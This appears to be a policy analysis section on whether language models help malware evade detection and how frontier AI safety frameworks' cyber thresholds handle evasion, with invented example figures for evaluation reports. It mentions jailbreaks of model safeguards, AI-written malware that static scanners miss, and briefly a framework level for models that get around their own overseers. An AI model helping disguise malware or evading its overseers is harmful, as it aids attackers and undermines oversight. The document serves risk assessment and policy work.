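Unit 42 thinks AI speeds up the writing of malware without making it better at evasion. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* similarly describes most activity as early-stage work that still relies heavily on people and traditional tools. Huntress's case and Arctic Wolf's count suggest a different risk. If every attacker has code that nobody has seen before, signatures lose much of their value.

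Both readings can be true because they mostly concern different detectors. A new script has no signature on its first day, but a behavioural product can still detect what it does. The cases from real attacks fit this division fairly well, but the evidence for each reading is weaker than its supporters suggest.

None of these companies has measured how long attackers take to write malware with and without a model, so the size of the gain in speed is unknown. Unit 42 inferred faster development from the dates of one program's versions. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) mentions productivity gains in malware development, and attackers would be unlikely to keep using models that slowed them down.

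Packers and crypting services already help malware evade signatures, so the claim about signatures has to allow for them. One way a model could still add to this is by writing code that is new by default. Maffia and colleagues' counts suggest that some attackers don't disguise their malware. If those attackers now have a model write their tools, they get an unfamiliar file without trying to evade detection.

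The other is that its code lacks the signs of a packer, as Unit 42 argued after its JavaScript experiment. This also applies to the Huntress script. A plain script that lists users and computers may look to a scanner like something an administrator wrote.

However, one-off code still has patterns. Arctic Wolf found its 22,331 files with signatures that matched patterns typical of the models' code rather than any one piece of malware. Hortea and colleagues also found shared patterns in their model-written programs. But defenders can't block everything that matches such signatures, because honest programmers use the same models and their code has the same patterns.

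A security company could test the two readings with data it already holds. It would take new malicious files of the same type from the same week, separate those with good evidence of AI authorship from the rest, and compare how many of each its product missed at first and how long it took to catch them. If the AI-linked files evaded detection no better than the others, Unit 42's reading would have much stronger support. But this comparison is getting harder to make. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", and if he is right, there will soon be few new files made without AI to compare against.

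## What the results mean for dangerous-capability thresholds

AI developers have to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release before anyone can compare attacks made with and without it. Many have published policies that set capability thresholds for this decision. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such policies. Evidence about evasion is relevant to the decision only if a threshold covers evasion and the evidence helps assess serious harm, not just whether scanners detect the malware.

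### What the thresholds cover

OpenAI still applies the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which has two levels of cyber capability. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one cyber level, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has none.

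The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to set their own "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk" for each risk they identify, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). OpenAI wrote a separate document with three tiers, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with the code and with Californian law.

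| Threshold | Definition of serious cyber capability | Evasion of detection |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | Implied at most |
| OpenAI, Critical | With tools but no human help, it writes exploits for unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or it carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Implied at most |
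| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Much the same as High, for help to small organisations | Named: one example is consistency in operations "to scale damage or avoid discovery" |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | Absent |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | Absent |
| EU code | Each company sets its own | Depends on the company |

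Whether OpenAI's main thresholds cover evasion depends on what "hardened" means. A hardened network could have EDR and a security team, or just have every update installed. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, found limited consensus on security best practice. Google DeepMind's framework has a level for "stealth", but it concerns models that get around their own overseers, not malware.

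Anthropic's policy used to be more explicit. The Frontier Model Forum recorded its wording in February 2026, when it included "extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions". Anthropic rewrote the policy later that month, and its thresholds now apply to chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate compliance framework, which California law requires.

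Anthropic lists obfuscation, packing, and getting past antivirus and EDR products among the uses that Claude Fable 5's filters are meant to block. Defenders regularly use these techniques too, but Anthropic prohibits them because they can do a lot of harm and are common in real attacks. A request for help with evasion can therefore lead to a refusal, but skill at evasion doesn't put a model above any threshold in Anthropic's main policy.

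The thresholds also concern very large harms. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The company's document for regulators sets a lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. A ransomware attack on a single company would normally fall far below either.

### Models above a threshold

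OpenAI has published the clearest record of models that reached a cyber threshold. In December 2025, it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' scores on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which competitors break into practice systems, had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High. GPT-5.6 Sol was also at that level.

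On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in a model then called Astra. It confirmed that classification on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

The evidence was almost entirely about exploits. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model's training data might have included the answers, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that had become public more recently. On that test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

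None of the results OpenAI gave for this decision measured detection. Irregular had found Astra hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evasion, so a model can apparently move from High to Critical with almost no measured improvement in evasion.

OpenAI responded to its August finding by pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of the model with tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. For the public release, OpenAI limited advanced cyber work to selected testers at first and trained the model to refuse more requests. Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests in tests designed to trick it, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

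Under its framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but some work on Astra continued while OpenAI strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It announced a revision on 18 August, then classified and released Astra under the existing definitions.

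Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold, but the company still restricts its models. It had kept Mythos Preview from the public, and Fable 5's filters are also meant to block exploit development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company lists large-scale discovery of software flaws among four catastrophic risks that governments should regulate. So the lack of a threshold doesn't show that a company considers the risk small.

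### From a scanner count to serious harm

An experiment may show that fewer scanners flag a piece of malware after a model rewrites it. To treat this as a dangerous capability, a developer would also need evidence that the rewritten file works and gets past live defences, that attackers can complete an attack with it, and that the harm exceeds what existing tools allow.

Laboratory experiments on both programs and scripts leave little doubt that a model can make known malware harder for static scanners to recognise, so that fewer of them flag it. Many of these experiments did not compare the model with an ordinary packer or obfuscator.

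There is much less evidence that working files get past live defences. About half of the successes in the *LLMalMorph* experiment were broken variants, and the experiment included no live defences. The most direct evidence comes from Outflank's specialised model, but it was not compared with existing tools. Telemetry could also provide evidence, but the few AI-linked files in Unit 42's 2026 count that reached protected computers all set off alerts.

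Tests on simulated networks, accidental break-ins and investigations of real intrusions show that models can complete long attacks, but none of them shows that an attack succeeded because a file was disguised.

Researchers need a control group or a strong baseline to show that the harm goes beyond what existing tools allow. RAND's trial had a control group but no active defenders. Britain's NCSC has seen little sign that AI-driven attacks achieve anything that was impossible before.

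No published study follows the same files through the whole sequence. Combining results from different studies doesn't solve this, because they used different malware, models and defences. But simple arithmetic shows what a gain at one point would be worth:

*completed attacks = attempts × share that pass the file scan × share of those that pass live defences × share of those that achieve their goal*

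As an invented example, suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts. With existing tools, 40% of the files pass the scan, 20% of those pass live defences and 25% of those achieve their goal, which makes 200 completed attacks. If a model raises the first share to 50% and the others stay the same, the total is 250. The gain of 10 percentage points on the scan raises the overall success rate by only half a point, from 2% to 2.5%, but that still means 50 more victims.

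The other shares might change. The gain could disappear if the model breaks some files or if EDR easily recognises how the additional files behave. It could also grow if the model helps at several points.

No published result on evasion would by itself justify placing a model above OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's threshold. Evasion could still matter a lot for a model that is strong at everything else. If such a model can break into almost any network but defenders catch 98% of its attacks, raising the share that go unnoticed from 2% to 4% would double the number that succeed. AI-driven attacks are often easy to detect now, so developers have reason to measure evasion even though their thresholds hardly mention it.

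### Added risk or absolute ability

Companies disagree about whether a threshold should depend on what a model adds to existing tools or on everything it can do. Amazon's threshold counts only what a model adds to publicly available research and tools. OpenAI tracks a type of risk only if attackers could not cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with existing tools such as those available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. If only the added capability counts, a model that hides malware no better than a packer does adds little risk.

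Other thresholds depend on a model's absolute ability. One of Meta's, which the Frontier Model Forum quotes, is the automated takeover of a company-sized network protected according to best practice. Like Meta's threshold, OpenAI's Critical level doesn't mention existing tools. Before 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable, whatever other companies did.

Supporters of measuring added risk also disagree about the baseline. OpenAI gives 2021 as an example, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, so both leave out today's language models. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards, uses a baseline that changes over time. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped someone find the flaw before then would have scored high, but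 one that does so today scores zero because every scanner can find it.

The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers succeed 20% of the time without AI, 45% with the best model already available and 50% with a new one. The new model adds 30 points over the baseline without AI, but only 5 over the moving baseline, which is the best available model. The best argument against relying on a moving baseline alone is that small increases add up. If six models in a row each add 5 points, attackers' success rate rises from 20% to 50%, though no developer has added much.

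For evasion, though, fixing the baseline at a past year causes a different problem, because defences change too. In another invented example, a packer from 2021 gets 15 of 100 files past the security products of 2026, and a model gets 35 past, an apparent uplift of 20 points. But a crypting service that has updated its methods every month also gets 35 past, so the model has added nothing. Google DeepMind's baseline seems better suited to evasion than a fixed year, since it can include up-to-date tools as long as they don't use generative AI.

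People who favour absolute thresholds or a safety margin also point to scale and the speed of progress. A gain that looks minor in a trial can matter when thousands of people use the same model. The Frontier Model Forum considers it an open question how to weigh small gains for many novices against a large gain for one attacker. Tests also go out of date quickly, as RAND's trial did before its results appeared. OpenAI's framework treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, and in its document for regulators, OpenAI describes treating models as above a threshold when it could not rule that out. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds to warn when a model might reach the real threshold before its next full assessment.

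One objection to a low absolute threshold is that it would catch abilities attackers have had for years. If the threshold were "can produce malware that scanners miss", GPT-3.5 would have crossed it with the keyloggers it rewrote for Huang and colleagues, and a competent programmer would cross it without a model. An absolute threshold for evasion only makes sense if the test is much harder, such as completing an attack on a network that security staff are actively defending.

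Safety margins also have drawbacks, some of which affect defenders. Anthropic widened the margin for Fable 5 so that its filters would miss fewer harmful requests, and accepts that they will block more harmless ones. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to create more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run. Blocking legitimate security work does little to stop attackers if they can get the same help from a packer.

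Anthropic changed its approach because it saw a collective action problem. It argues in its policy that if one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It must still report absolute risk, and its board and an independent trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument that other models are just as dangerous.

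In its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI prefers honesty about these limits to promises that a company won't keep, but worries that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. A threshold based on added risk is easy to abuse if the company chooses the baseline after seeing the results.

The two approaches can work together if each is used to answer a different question. To find out whether a model helps with evasion, researchers have to compare it with the tools attackers already have. When a company decides how much uncertainty to accept, it should assume that a newer model, or a more skilled user of the same one, may do more than the test showed. It should also track the total gain since before language models, so that a series of small gains doesn't go unnoticed.

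### Models outside the thresholds

METR's list of twelve companies omits DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, three leading Chinese developers of open models. California's law and Anthropic's recommendations to the industry also try to spare smaller companies. Most of these exemptions make sense for cost reasons, but because of them a threshold can limit access to one company's model without limiting access to the ability.

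The best open models are only about half a year behind closed ones on AISI's cyber tasks, so a threshold at OpenAI or Anthropic mainly gives defenders more time. Once a developer releases an open model, it can't withdraw downloaded copies, and users can remove the model's safeguards.

OpenAI's framework lets it lower its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind considers what other publicly available models can do when it decides how much risk remains. These rules are reasonable for a single company, but if every developer follows them, the least careful one can lower the standard for the others.

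A general threshold can miss the risk from specialised models, even at a careful company. Outflank's small model did far better on its one evasion task than the general models it was compared with. A low score for a general model therefore doesn't show what someone could achieve by training an open version for that task. Under OpenAI's framework, testing should include such training if a company plans to release the model's weights (the numbers people need to run or retrain it). This is sensible for any open release, though nobody can test every possible specialisation.

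Large developers' thresholds are probably better suited to writing exploits than to evading malware detection. The best exploit results have come from the newest and largest models, which few companies can build. For evasion, an attacker skilled at training models may need only a small one, and attackers can also buy evasion services that don't use AI. Limits on large models would not prevent either.

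### What an evaluation would have to report

Companies make most of these decisions themselves, and outsiders can check a company's judgment only if it publishes enough detail. At OpenAI, an internal group weighs the test results along with everything else it knows, and the company's leaders decide. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses moderate concern about the 2025 framework's thresholds, especially for cyber. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, criticises DeepMind's framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

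A report on evasion would need more than a single detection rate. The invented results below show what a useful one could contain. Each group prepares 200 files with a current crypting service or the best other non-AI tools, and two of the groups also have the model. The researchers test every file against the same up-to-date EDR product.

| Result | Novices, existing tools | Novices, tools and model | Experts, existing tools | Experts, tools and model |
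|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files that still work | 180 | 170 | 196 | 196 |
| Working files that raise no alert on day one | 10 | 30 | 40 | 46 |
| The same files, retested after two weeks of updates | 2 | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| Cost per working file with no alert on day one | $120 | $50 | $90 | $85 |

On the first day, novices seem to gain most from the model. Their success rate rises from 5% to 15%, while that of experts rises from 20% to 23%, a difference that could easily be chance. Two weeks later, novices with the model are only 2 percentage points ahead of those without it, while experts are 9 points ahead. Which result matters more depends on how long the attacker needs to stay hidden.

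Novices with the model pay less than half as much per success as novices without it, counting their time and failed attempts, so they could afford more attempts. The success rates don't reflect this difference in cost.

The report should also give the number of people in each group, since 200 files from five people are much weaker evidence than the same number from 100 people. It should state the security product's version and settings, whether anyone was responding to its alerts, and how the researchers accounted for changes in the product during the test.

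The company has to decide in advance what result would matter. The Frontier Model Forum notes that several thresholds depend on words like "significant" or "material", which leaves developers to judge how much uplift is acceptable. A company could commit, for example, to stronger safeguards if the model at least doubles experts' success rate after two weeks of updates. The invented results would meet that threshold, because the model raises the experts' count from 12 files to 30, even though it gives them almost no gain on the first day.

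A company could publish totals like these without releasing the files or explaining how they were made. It could share the sensitive details only with outside reviewers, much as Anthropic's policy provides for external review of its risk reports.
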